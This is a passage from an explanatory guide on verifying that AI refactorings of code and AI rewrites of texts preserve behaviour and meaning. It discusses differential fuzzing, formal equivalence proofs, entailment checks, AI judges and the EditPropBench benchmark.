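A *flaky* test can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code. To allow for this, Thillen and colleagues ran each project's tests five times on the original code and five times on the developers' version. They accepted an agent's version if it passed at least as many tests as the run with the fewest passes and failed no more than the run with the most failures.

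Suppose a project has 100 tests, and between 97 and 99 pass on each run. An agent's version is acceptable if at least 97 pass. The agent could break two tests that always passed before and still be within this limit if the tests with varying results happened to pass. Comparing the results test by test would avoid this, because a test that passes every time on the original and fails every time on the rewrite almost certainly indicates a real difference.

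Like any check against the original code, characterization tests preserve its bugs too. Suppose a refund produces a total of −10 and `shipping` returns 5, although a refund shouldn't have a shipping fee. If an AI corrects this while refactoring, the test will fail. It should fail, because the refund page may already subtract the mistaken 5, and the correction would then create a new error. The programmer should label the test as a record of doubtful behavior so that nobody mistakes it for a requirement. If the shop wants to fix the bug, it can request that separately and update the test at the same time.

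Many programs have few tests or none, and the published results are less informative about them. SWE-Refactor excludes refactorings that no test exercises, and RefactorAssist uses only projects with at least 1,000 working tests. Cordeiro and colleagues warn that results could be worse where tests are incomplete.

An AI can write the missing tests, preferably before it refactors the code, so that the expected results come from the original. *AI-Assisted Unit Test Writing and Test-Driven Code Refactoring* (2026) notes that tests written by language models cover more code than those from other automated methods, but still have fairly low coverage and break easily. Mutation testing can show which parts of the code the tests leave unchecked.

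*Managing the Stochastic* notes that code which is hard to characterize with tests is often unused, handles errors that can't occur, or depends on the exact timing of several processes. It recommends that a person examine such code, because automated tests may never trigger the behavior that matters.

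## Finding differences the tests miss, and proving there are none

The shop's two tests missed the AI's mistake in `shipping`, which affects only orders of exactly 50. A programmer can have a machine look for such cases by running both versions on thousands of inputs, or try to prove that no input gives different results.

### Differential fuzzing

*Differential testing* runs the original and the rewrite on the same inputs and compares the results. A *fuzzer* is a program that generates large numbers of inputs automatically, and differential testing with a fuzzer is *differential fuzzing*. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) describes a tool that does this for Python and Java in four steps:

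1. Work out which inputs are valid. A language model reads the original program and an example input, then writes a generator that turns random bytes into valid inputs. For a binary search, which only works on sorted lists, the generator produces sorted lists and a target that is sometimes in the list and sometimes not.
2. Check the generator on 100 random byte sequences. Each must produce an input that the original accepts. If any fail, the model sees the errors and tries again, with three attempts in all.
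3. Generate inputs, by default until there are 1,000 different ones or 60 seconds have passed. The fuzzer records which parts of the two programs each input runs, and uses this to create variations that reach new parts.
4. Run both versions on every input and compare the results. Any difference gives the programmer a *counterexample*, an input that anyone can run again to confirm the problem.

The first step prevents false alarms. Two correct binary searches could return different wrong answers on an unsorted list, but the difference wouldn't matter to anyone who uses them properly, on sorted lists.

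The tool compares only returned values and printed output, so it would miss a new log entry. It also counts two failures as agreement, even if the errors differ. Because the generator has to produce inputs that the original accepts, the tool probably wouldn't detect it if `shipping` stopped rejecting a total entered as text.

Dristi and Dwyer tested the tool on 500 pairs of programs. In some pairs, the two versions had been written independently and the benchmarks' tests had shown that they differed. The tool detected the difference in 92 percent of these pairs. Kimi K2.5, the best of three language models that judged the pairs by reading the code, detected it in 82 percent. Because ordinary tests had caught the differences that the tool missed, a programmer should run both the tool and the tests.

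A stronger model might judge better, but asking it repeatedly doesn't guarantee that it will catch every bug. In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, GPT-5.4 judged refactorings with 93.8 percent accuracy on its first attempt but missed one bug in all five runs.

### What fuzzing found in AI refactorings

In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (February 2026), Dristi and Dwyer measured how often passing tests give false reassurance. They asked six language models to make 364 Python programs faster and, separately, simpler. They told the models to return the code unchanged if they couldn't improve it safely.

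This produced 4,368 refactorings. The researchers removed those that didn't compile or ran for too long, then ran each of the remaining 3,538 on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. They counted a refactoring as not equivalent if even one result differed. The share that failed this check ranged from 19 percent for GPT-4o to 35 percent for Codestral.

The programs came from three public collections, each with its own tests:

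| Collection | Average tests per program | Not equivalent | Of these, passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 3.0 | 194 of 766 | 42 (21.7%) |
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 333 of 1,507 | 69 (20.7%) |
| APPS | 21.2 | 406 of 1,265 | 91 (22.4%) |

Altogether, 202 of the 933 non-equivalent refactorings passed the existing tests. If every equivalent refactoring also passed, about 7 percent of the refactorings that passed were not equivalent. APPS has the most tests, but they missed the largest share of non-equivalent refactorings. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of its tests check the same paths through the code, though APPS also has longer programs, which may be harder to test.

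Across all six models, about 26 percent of rewrites broke the program, whether the request was for simpler or faster code. GPT-4o, however, broke fewer programs when simplifying than when optimizing in all three collections. On HumanEval, 8.5 percent of its simplifications changed the results, compared with 19.7 percent of its optimizations.

All six models are weaker than the best models of late 2026, so these failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Newer studies of refactoring mostly rely on ordinary tests, and some also use old models. The best model in Cordeiro and colleagues' August 2026 study was GPT-4o, with a pass rate of 80.8 percent. Thillen and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on much larger refactorings, but their results also depend on each project's tests. The share of faults that tests miss may have changed less than the failure rates, since it depends on the tests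 as well as the model.

### What thousands of matching results prove

Suppose a fuzzer tests `shipping` with whole-number totals from 0 to 200, each equally likely. Only one of the 201 totals exposes the AI's mistake, so *n* independent draws all miss it with probability (200/201)ⁿ:

| Possible totals | 200 draws | 1,000 draws | 100,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole amounts from 0 to 200 | 0.37 | 0.007 | Almost 0 |
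| Amounts in cents from 0.00 to 200.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.007 |

A thousand random totals are plenty to find the difference if the totals are whole amounts, but will rarely be enough if they include cents. Guiding the fuzzer toward code it hasn't run wouldn't help much here, because totals of 20 and 80 already run every branch of both versions. It would be better to add each constant in the code, such as 50, and its neighboring values to the inputs.

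A programmer who doesn't know where the mistake is can still estimate how common differences could be. Let *p* be the share of inputs on which the two versions differ. The chance that *n* independent draws show no difference is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that would still allow a clean run 5 percent of the time, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: if *n* independent draws show no difference, one can be 95 percent confident that *p* is below about 3/n. After 1,000 matching results, the limit is 0.3 percent. The AI's mistake affects 0.5 percent of the whole-number totals, which is above that limit, so 1,000 matches would lead to the wrong conclusion. The table shows that this would happen only 0.7 percent of the time.

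Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 participants, and also recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects. The same question applies to a fuzzer that compares only returned values, since it can't detect other differences in behavior.

Fuzzers often break the rule's assumptions. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that a fuzzer isn't making independent draws when it builds new inputs from successful earlier ones. *STADS* (2018), which adapts ecologists' methods for estimating how many species remain undiscovered, found that this bias strongly affects estimates early in a run and matters less as discoveries slow down. Discarding repeated inputs also breaks the assumption of independence, but it makes the tests less likely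 to miss a difference. If there are 201 possible whole-number totals, the chance of missing the total 50 is 37 percent with 200 random draws that may repeat, and 0.5 percent with 200 different ones.

The largest problem may be that *p* is a share of the fuzzer's inputs, not of customers' orders. Many customers add items until they qualify for free shipping, so orders of exactly 50 could be far more common than one in 201, and the shop would hear about the mistake quickly.

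### Running old and new side by side

Running both versions during ordinary use is one way to get realistic inputs. The developers of the web browser Ladybird did this in 2026 after moving part of its JavaScript engine, LibJS, from C++ to Rust, a programming language that protects better against memory errors. That part translates JavaScript into bytecode, the simpler instructions that the rest of the engine runs.

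*Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes how the project's founder directed Claude Code and Codex through hundreds of small prompts, then had different models review the code for mistakes. The port produced around 25,000 lines of Rust in about two weeks. Kling estimates that it would have taken several months by hand.

From the start, Kling required the two versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. They did so on 52,898 tests from the standard JavaScript test suite and 12,461 of Ladybird's own. Kling then browsed the web with both versions running at once and compared their output for every piece of JavaScript. By the end of February, the Rust version was the default on every platform, according to Ladybird (2026).

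Comparing bytecode is stricter than checking whether web pages look right. A wrong instruction shows up immediately, even if it would affect the page only after an unusual click. But the comparison covers only the JavaScript included in the tests and Kling's browsing, and Kling doesn't report how many pages that was.

To match the C++ version exactly, the Rust version copies details such as how the C++ code assigns temporary storage, and Kling acknowledges that the result isn't natural Rust. The developers plan to simplify the code once they are ready to retire the C++ version. They will then need another version to compare with, and the current Rust code would be an obvious choice.

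### When a proof is possible

Equivalence is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can always decide whether two others are equivalent. For any program P, suppose one function returns 5, and another first runs P and then returns 5. The two functions behave the same only if P eventually stops. So a program that could always decide equivalence could also decide whether any program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

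Many particular cases are still easy. With 201 possible totals, a computer can simply try them all. With too many to try, it can pass the question to a *solver*, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula. Here is the question for `shipping`, in a language that most solvers accept:

```text
(declare-const total Int)
(define-fun old () Int (ite (>= total 50) 0 5))
(define-fun new () Int (ite (> total 50) 0 5))
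(assert (not (= old new)))
(check-sat)
```

The second and third lines define the two fees, with `ite` meaning "if, then, else". The fourth requires the fees to differ, and the last checks whether any total makes them differ. The answer is "sat", short for satisfiable, and the only solution is a total of 50.

For `total > 49`, which is equivalent to the original when totals are whole numbers, the solver would return "unsat". This result covers all whole numbers, not just those up to 200. But the proof covers only the declared inputs, so if the first line allowed fractions, the solver would find a difference again, for instance at 49.99.

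### Proving that two versions of a program agree

In *Regression Verification*, Strichman and Godlin apply this idea to whole C programs. Their method merges the old and new versions into one program that runs both on the same input and asserts that chosen values are equal. An existing checker, CBMC, then looks for an input that violates the assertion.

CBMC avoids undecidability by limiting how many times each loop can run, but this can hide a difference. The landlord's faulty `total_rent` function, which returned after the first rent, gives the right answer for a list with one rent. A check limited to one pass through the loop would find no difference, unless it also tried an empty list. CBMC can separately check whether a loop could exceed its limit. If it could, the result is incomplete.

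Godlin and Strichman argue in *Regression verification* that proving two similar versions of a program equivalent is often easier than proving one of them correct. One reason is that nobody has to specify what the program should do. Another is that the problem divides naturally into smaller ones, because most functions are the same in both versions.

For an unchanged function *f*, the checker can ignore the code and use one rule:

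if x = x′ and g = g′, then f(x, g) = f′(x′, g′).

Here *x* stands for the inputs, *g* for any shared variables that the function reads, and the marks indicate the new version. The full rule also covers variables that the function changes. Suppose an AI leaves `shipping` unchanged but rewrites an invoice from `total + shipping(total)` to `shipping(total) + total`. The checker can treat the shipping fee as an unknown number *s* and only has to prove that total + s = s + total.

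Ignoring the function's code can cause false alarms. If the old program calls `shipping(100)` and the new one calls `shipping(200)`, both fees are zero. But the rule guarantees equal outputs only for equal inputs, so the checker has to allow for the fees being different. It could settle the question by analyzing the function's code, but that takes more work.

What a proof guarantees also depends on how it defines "equivalent." *Regression Verification for unbalanced recursive functions* (Strichman and Veitsman, 2016) uses *partial equivalence*, which requires equal results only when both programs finish. By that definition, a version of `shipping` that runs forever is equivalent to the original. Anyone relying on such a proof needs a separate check that the rewrite finishes.

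### Proofs that allow a requested change

Full equivalence is the wrong goal when the user has asked for a bug fix, since the fix is supposed to change something. *SymDiff* (Lahiri, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2012) describes a Microsoft tool that checks whether two versions of a program are equivalent and displays differences in their behavior. The tool works on Boogie, an intermediate language into which other tools can translate several programming languages. *Mutual Summaries* (Hawblitzel, Kawaguchi and colleagues) extends it to check relationships other than equivalence between two versions. If a shop asks an AI to make shipping free on more orders, for example, the relationship to check could be that no customer pays more than before.

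*Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) proves only the behavior that the rest of the program uses. In its example, a function should reduce a box's width and height by 2, but the old version reduces only the width. Another function calls it and reads only the width. A full comparison of the old and fixed versions would report a difference, although the caller gets the same result from both.

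In their system, a language model proposes a condition that the old function should meet, in this case that the new width is the old width minus 2. A verifier checks that the old function always meets this condition. It then checks the new function against the condition instead of against the old code. The first check rejects any false condition, so nobody has to trust the model.

On EqBench, a collection of C programs, the system produced no false proofs among the pairs it could decide, and it found nine pairs wrongly labeled as equivalent. The guarantee covers only inputs on which both versions finish. It also depends on knowing what callers use, since a second caller that reads the height might have relied on the old mistake.

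### Checking each translation

Compilers, which translate programs into a form that computers can run, present a similar problem, because it is very hard to prove that a compiler always works. In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed checking each translation after the compiler produces it. This approach also suits AI systems, because nobody can prove in advance that a language model will always preserve a program's behavior.

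Alive2 applies translation validation to LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that it checks *refinement* instead of equivalence. The new code may do only what the old code was allowed to do.

In one Alive2 example, the old function divides *x* by *y*, and the new one does the same except that it returns 8888 when *y* is zero. LLVM leaves division by zero undefined, so this is a valid refinement. The reverse change is not, because it would replace a defined result with undefined behavior, and Alive2 reports *y* = 0 as the counterexample. Someone checking an AI's rewrite should be more careful about allowing changes in undefined cases, because a program's users may depend on what it happens to do in a case that its documentation leaves open.

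In *Alive2*, Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran the tool of the same name on LLVM's own tests and reported 47 new bugs. The tests had passed because many of them checked very little. For example, a test of an optimization that replaces division with a faster "shift" instruction might check only that a shift appears somewhere in the result.

Alive2's developers set out to avoid false alarms and accepted that the tool would miss some bugs. It examines only a limited number of passes through each loop and can't check changes that involve several functions. The solver may also run out of time, particularly on calculations with decimal fractions, and a timeout isn't evidence for or against the rewrite.

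### Proofs written by AI

An AI could also supply a proof that its rewrite is equivalent to the original. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) describe a November 2026 test in which five recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had to prove 200 pairs of programs equivalent. The programs were written in two small languages with unfamiliar rules.

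One pair of programs draws a row of pixels, and both versions must reset *x* and *y* to zero for each pixel. The original resets them at the end of one pixel, while the faster version does so at the start of the next. When asked for an ordinary explanation, Opus 5.5 correctly concluded that the programs were equivalent. But it also wrongly claimed that *x* and *y* always match between pixels. In one run, they were (0, 0) in the original and (5, 0) in the faster version. A reader could easily accept this explanation because its conclusion is right.

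The researchers therefore had the models write proofs as a series of small claims, each about matching pieces of the two programs. A checker tests each claim and checks whether the claims fit together. The models can leave a claim as an assumption for a solver to check.

On the first attempt, the checker accepted between 36 and 94 percent of proofs, depending on the model, and 56.4 percent overall. After the models received feedback on which steps had failed and revised them, the overall rate rose to 80 percent, and the two strongest models exceeded 97 percent. Using a model to check the steps is less reliable. The models accepted 27 of 411 claims that the solver showed to be false.

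The solver may contribute more to an accepted proof than the model does. On 146 tasks that both models completed, GPT-6.1 Sol left assumptions covering 6.6 percent of the programs' statements, while GPT-6 Luna left assumptions covering 76.6 percent. The solver's contribution matters for measuring a model's reasoning, but less for someone who only wants to know whether a rewrite is safe. The programs were also small, all the pairs were equivalent, and some of the solver's checks had limits like CBMC's, so the results don't show how often a model could prove that its own rewrite of a large program is safe.

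### What happens to a proof after refactoring

Some programs come with a proof that they meet a written specification. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, examined in October 2026 whether such proofs still work after a refactoring. They used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Simple rules, with no AI involved, produced 458 refactored versions of 185 short programs. The study enforced six invariants mechanically:

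- The specification stays the same, which the researchers confirm with a hash.
- The proof under test stays the same, byte for byte, again confirmed with a hash.
- The old and new programs give equal results for every input. Lean must accept a separate proof of this, called a certificate.
- The file that tests the old proof can't use the certificate.
- No file contains a new unproved assumption or a placeholder such as `sorry`, which Lean accepts in place of any proof.
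- The program keeps its public name, inputs and output type.

The *proof survival rate* is the share of refactorings after which the original proof still works. The programs' human-written proofs and those of three AI models that specialize in proofs gave these rates:

| Refactoring | Human-written proofs | AI-written proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Give the result a name before returning it | 100% | 100% |
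| Reverse a condition and swap its branches | 66.7% | 87.5–100% |
| Swap two operands, as in a + b and b + a | 18.2% | 54.5–60.6% |
| Move one branch into a new function | 18.2% | 20–25% |
| Move the whole body into a new function | 2.2% | 10–25% |

On tasks with both human-written and AI-written proofs, the AI-written ones survived 16 to 20 percentage points more often overall. Those comparisons cover only 21 to 25 very short programs, and the people weren't trying to write proofs that would last. The AI models proved only 14 to 16 percent of the original tasks in five attempts.

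When a proof fails after one of these refactorings, the program still meets its specification, because the certificate shows that it gives the same results as the old program. The proof fails because its steps refer to details of the old code. Someone who needs only the guarantee could combine the old proof with the certificate, but the study prohibits this so that it can measure the old proof alone.

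The automatic search certified only 50 of the 122 versions with swapped operands as equivalent, mainly because it couldn't construct the longer arguments that recursive programs need. The other 72 may well be equivalent too.

Most of the broken proofs that Mandiga and Li tried to repair needed very little work. When moving code into a new function broke a proof, adding that function's name in one place fixed 109 of 139 cases. An edit contract for a program with a Lean proof can therefore let an AI change the proof, because Lean will check it again. The contract must still prevent the AI from changing the specification or adding assumptions.

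## Checking facts, wording and formatting in rewritten documents

Unlike code, a letter or an essay can't be run to compare outputs, so a checker has to compare the texts. Even a request to fix only the grammar can change the meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three AI models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, along with experts' feedback, and asked for several kinds of revision, including one that was supposed to correct the grammar and leave the content alone. One student had argued that the benefits of these cars didn't yet outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps the country wasn't ready for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit removed "perhaps" and changed the reason to say that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits. The essay still concluded that the country wasn't ready, but the reason now supported the opposite view.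 The experts' feedback, which covered content as well as wording, may have encouraged the change, but a student who wanted only grammar corrections could easily miss it.

No single check finds every change of this kind. It makes sense to start with checks that are cheap and exact, and leave judgments about meaning until the end. Suppose a school asks an AI to make this notice friendlier without changing what it tells parents:

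```text
Parents must return the consent form by 3 May.
Ms Khan will lead 42 pupils and 5 adults.
Pupils may bring a phone.
The coach often arrives late.
```

| Check, in order | A change it catches | A change it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match of the first sentence | "must" becomes "should" | A new sentence says late forms are fine |
| Numbers, names and dates | 3 May becomes 5 May | "must" becomes "should" |
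| Number of sentences | The sentence about phones disappears | A sentence about packed lunches replaces it |
| Entailment in both directions | "often" becomes "always" | The deadline moves from the top to the bottom |
| The question "When is the form due?" | "by 3 May" becomes "soon" | "must" becomes "should" |
| An AI judge | "may bring" becomes "may not bring" | "often" becomes "always" in a heavily reworded notice |

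### Exact wording, facts and counts

The school can't require an exact match for the whole notice, because then the AI couldn't make it friendlier. Exact matching suits the few sentences whose exact wording matters, such as a deadline or a legal warning.

For the other sentences, a program can extract the numbers, names, dates, citations and defined terms from both versions and check for any that are missing or new. It should also record what each value belongs to. If the AI changes "42 pupils and 5 adults" to "5 pupils and 42 adults", comparing the numbers alone would miss the error. A citation can also end up attached to a different claim. Defined terms need an exact comparison because the document gives them a fixed meaning. If a contract defines "Premises" as a building and its yard, replacing the term with "building" leaves out the yard.

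The words around a value can also change its meaning. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) gives an example in which "roughly 1.5 percent" becomes "exactly 1.5 percent", a change that comparing only the numbers would miss. In one of Wu and Wu's tasks, an agent correctly changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance but left out the condition that the invoice had to be compliant, which a check of the deadline alone would not catch.

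A checker can also use facts about a particular kind of document. *Grounded Optimization* (Indukuri and Agrawal, 2026) describes a system that rewrites résumés to suit a job advertisement. In one test without the system's safeguards, a model changed two Amazon cloud services in a candidate's work history to their Microsoft equivalents. To catch this, the system searches each job description in the original and rewritten résumés for 257 cloud services, and fails the description if the rewrite adds a provider. The system also gives the model the release dates of various technologies, so that it doesn't add software from 2022 to a job that ended in 2021.

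Counting the parts of a document can also catch missing content. Models often condense a list when asked to improve it, and in a résumé they may drop the achievements that set a candidate apart. Before each rewrite, Indukuri and Agrawal's system records a *structural signature*, which is the number of jobs and the number of bullet points under each. The rewrite must have at least as many jobs, and each job may lose at most one bullet point. A résumé whose three jobs have 8, 6 and 5 bullet points can therefore pass with 7, 5 and 4, even though three achievements may be missing.

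If the rewrite fails three times, the system keeps the model's bullet points and adds original ones from the end of the list to restore the count. This merge can lose bullet points, although Indukuri and Agrawal say it can't. Suppose the original list is A, B, C, D, E and the model returns improved versions of A, D and E. The system adds the original fourth and fifth bullet points, producing A, D, E, D, E. The count is right, but B and C are missing. To prevent this, the system would have to match each new bullet point with the old one it came from.

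The system has five layers of protection: written rules in the prompt, release dates, the search for cloud providers, the structural signature, and a second model that reviews the result. Indukuri and Agrawal tested it on 25 invented résumés. With no protection, GPT-4.1-nano produced 2.48 detected errors per résumé. Written rules alone reduced this to zero, while all five layers together left 0.12. Indukuri and Agrawal think some of the remaining errors were false alarms, such as "Senior Data Analyst" becoming "Lead Data Analyst", but an employer who checks references might consider that change a real error.

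The paper concludes that written rules alone are not enough for weaker models or at higher temperatures (a setting that makes a model's output more varied). But it tests the rules alone only with GPT-4.1-nano at a temperature of zero, where they worked perfectly. Its other experiments compare no protection with all five layers, so the evidence is indirect. Even with all five layers, which include the rules, technologies from the wrong period got through once at a temperature of zero and four times at the highest setting. The rules evidently don't prevent every error, but the experiments can't show how many more there would have been without the other layers.

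The figures for cloud providers are even less informative. The same function removes these errors and then counts them, so the full system always scores zero, as Indukuri and Agrawal acknowledge.

### Whether each version follows from the other

One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A checker needs to test this in both directions, because each direction detects different changes:

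| Change to the notice | Does the original entail the rewrite? | Does the rewrite entail the original? |
|---|---|---|
| "often" becomes "always" | No | Yes |
| "must" becomes "should" | Yes | No |
| The sentence about phones disappears | Yes | No |
| "Lunch is included" appears | No | Yes |
| 3 May becomes 5 May | No | No |

The AI has added or strengthened something if the original doesn't entail the rewrite, and removed or weakened something if the rewrite doesn't entail the original. Looking only for contradictions can miss these changes. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) compares two ways of making emotional texts calmer, one of which also adds explanatory text. A model judged that the original entailed the rewrite in 95.1 percent of cases with the simpler method, but only 27.8 percent with the one that adds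 text. Contradictions rose only from 1.9 to 3.6 percent, and a general score for similarity of meaning fell only from 0.846 to 0.827. The additions may have been useful to readers, but if the user had asked for none, neither the contradiction rate nor the similarity score would have revealed them.

Language models usually make these judgments, and they may not distinguish "must" from "should". *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) tested how readily older models, including GPT-4o, classify sentences as obligations. In one collection, the rate was 98 percent with either word. In another, it was 86 percent with "must" and 79 percent with "should". The models were classifying single sentences, so they might do better when comparing two. But a checker that tests only whether the consent form is still an obligation could easily accept the weaker wording.

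A check should also cover the opposite change, where advice becomes an order. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) reports that AI-generated text contains "should" and "have to" less often than human writing, but "must" and "need to" as often or more. The comparison doesn't follow individual sentences through a rewrite, so it doesn't prove that models turn advice into orders, but it is a good reason to check for changes in both directions. For certainty, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) counts upward shifts, such as "may" becoming "is", separately from downward ones, because the two could cancel out in a single average.

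Question answering is easier to inspect. A person or a model writes questions about the original, answers them from each version, and compares the answers. If the friendlier notice no longer gives a date for the consent form, the failure is obvious and easy to explain to the school. But the check misses changes that no question covers, which might include whether the form is compulsory.

*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) used a related check on reworded test questions. Language models rewrote the questions in different people's writing styles, and two models then checked whether the correct answer still followed from the new text. The paper used the cases where the two disagreed to put error bars on its results. A school could send such cases to a person for review.

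### How far to trust an AI judge

An AI judge reads both versions and decides whether the meaning is the same. This is flexible, but Kaliutau found that the verdict can depend on how much else has changed. For each of 80 passages, Kaliutau altered one word or phrase that affects certainty, frequency or precision. Four AI judges saw the altered passage, and also a broader rewrite that kept the altered sentence word for word but reworded everything around it. They should have rejected both. In a third test, they saw the broader rewrite again with a short checklist. These are the numbers they wrongly approved:

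| Judge | Altered sentence only | Broader rewrite | Broader rewrite with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

One passage originally began "We often mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek, the judge, rejected a version that changed only "often" to "always". It approved the broader rewrite, which made the same change, and described that change as "minor" in its explanation.

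With the checklist, DeepSeek rejected the same rewrite. Judges using the checklist had to look at each factual claim, qualification and negation, and at possibility, necessity, frequency, scope and cause. A change in certainty was enough to reject a rewrite even if the gist was the same, so part of the improvement may come from a clearer standard rather than closer reading. Either way, asking a judge only whether the meaning is preserved isn't enough.

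The checklist could also make judges too strict. As a control, Kaliutau included versions with only a new heading, which the judges should have accepted. GLM accepted 74 of 78 without the checklist and 69 of 77 with it. The study didn't include full rewrites that preserved the meaning, so it can't show how many good rewrites the checklist would reject. A review of 24 of the broader rewrites found that 20 might have changed something besides the planted word. The judges therefore often had more than one possible reason to reject them, which makes the approvals look worse.

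A checker could reduce the problem by matching each sentence of the rewrite with its original and showing the judge one pair at a time, since most judges did much better when little else had changed. It would still need a separate check for sentences the AI added or removed.

People don't always provide a clear standard either. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language researchers judged whether rewritten scientific claims kept their meaning. One reported a change in 4.7 percent of cases, and another in 32.7 percent. A judge that agrees with one will disagree with the other, so anyone validating a judge against human opinions needs to give the people precise instructions too.

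### Sentences that have to change as well

The school's notice was supposed to keep all its facts, but when an edit is meant to change a fact, other sentences may have to change too. A checker that protects those sentences will reject a good edit. Kruthof's benchmark EditPropBench measures how well AI systems find these sentences in scientific manuscripts.

Each of its 122 tasks gives an AI a manuscript and one fact to change. A program generated the manuscripts from a graph of facts, and a language model then made the wording more natural. They are synthetic because Kruthof needed to know which sentences depend on each fact, and real papers rarely include that information. Every sentence belongs to one of three classes. A *direct target* states the fact to be changed, a *required update* depends on it, and a *protected* sentence is unrelated to it.

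In one task, the number of documents in a collection falls from 215 to 80. Here is a ten-sentence version of that manuscript:

| Sentence | Class |
|---|---|
| 1. The collection contains 215 documents. | Direct target |
| 2. We test editing across 215 documents. | Required update |
| 3. This is a medium-scale benchmark. | Required update |
| 4. It is neither tiny nor sprawling. | Required update |
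| 5. Our setup spans a few hundred items. | Required update |
| 6. Two people checked each document. | Protected |
| 7–10. Four sentences about the authors, funding, license and software. | Protected |

EditPropBench gives three main scores:

- Local Edit Success (LES) is the share of direct targets that the AI updated correctly.
- Edit-Ripple Adherence (ERA) is the share of required updates that it made correctly.
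- Collateral Damage Rate (CDR) is the share of protected sentences that it damaged.

| Revision | LES | ERA | CDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original returned unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only sentence 1 corrected | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "215" replaced by "80" and "medium-scale" by "small-scale" throughout | 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 0 |
| Sentences 1, 2, 3 and 5 corrected, but "Two people" becomes "Three people" | 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
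| Empty document | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The best possible revision has an LES and ERA of 1 and a CDR of 0. An empty document and an unchanged original both lack the requested edit, but the empty document also loses all the content that should have been kept.

Models rarely had trouble with sentences like 2 and 3, which repeat the number or use a standard label. Sentences like 4 and 5, whose wording depends on the fact without using either, were much harder. Kruthof scored 461 such cases, and the five systems' ERA ranged from 0.148 to 0.705, with Claude Opus 4.7 scoring highest. It failed to make the update in 111 cases, mostly by leaving the sentence unchanged, and made only a partial update in 8. In 17 more, it correctly removed the outdated wording but got no credit. Counting those 17 would raise its ERA to about 0.74.

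Opus 4.7's ERA on the hard cases fell to 0.555 when it had to write a short plan of its edits first, possibly because the plan left out some of the affected sentences and the model then followed the plan.

An average over all the required updates would hide these failures. On a mixed set that included easy cases, GPT-5 mini had an ERA of 0.904 and simple find-and-replace had 0.750, even though find-and-replace scores zero on the hard cases.

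Kruthof reports no CDR for the individual models, so the published results show how often models miss a required consequence, but not how often they change something they should have left alone. The appendix gives a CDR only for manuscripts returned unchanged. These should score zero, but they averaged 0.007 because the AI judge reported damage in identical sentences. Kruthof had to raise the permitted maximum for any one manuscript from 0.05 to 0.10 to allow for one of these false alarms. A checker can avoid such errors by comparing the text first and sending only altered sentences to the judge.

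#### Testing the scores and the judge

Kruthof also tried to cheat the benchmark with simple programs. One returned the manuscript unchanged and another returned an empty document. Others updated only some of the required sentences, added cautious phrases without correcting anything, or returned only the beginning of the manuscript. Kruthof had set limits in advance on what most of these programs could achieve, and none exceeded its limit. The results for the shortened manuscripts and for one of the partial revisions were inconclusive on the full set, because the test depends partly on making the direct edit, and those programs made it too rarely.

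Another program corrected only the direct targets. Its ERA was just 0.041, so an AI can't score well by making only the obvious edit. Anyone designing a preservation score could test it the same way, since it takes little effort to run a few programs that should clearly fail and check that they do.

The judge accounted for 295 of the 325 successes behind Opus 4.7's score of 0.705, because correct rewordings rarely matched the benchmark's list of accepted phrases. For example, after the number of tested models fell from six to four, Opus correctly changed "intermediate coverage" to "narrow coverage", which wasn't on the list.

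The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave three verdicts on each case. It distinguished damage from harmless rewording in 95 percent of 60 specially written examples of protected sentences, and it classified all 20 examples of required updates correctly. Replacing it with a Llama model didn't change the ranking of the systems Kruthof rescored, so Claude's high score probably doesn't come from the judge's bias toward Claude models.

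Kruthof and an outside rater then assessed 64 examples by hand. The outside rater and the judge agreed closely on whether a hard case had been updated, with a κ of 0.871 (κ measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But the κ between the two people on whether a sentence *should* have changed was slightly below zero. κ can be very low when nearly all the answers are the same, so this result may be less serious than it looks. Even so, the human check supports the judge's verdicts on what changed much better than it supports the benchmark's decisions about what had to change.

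A language model searched 199 recent papers about benchmarks and datasets and found that 37.2 percent contain descriptions that depend on a number, such as "large-scale". No one has yet tested how well models update such papers.

#### Mapping the links before the edit

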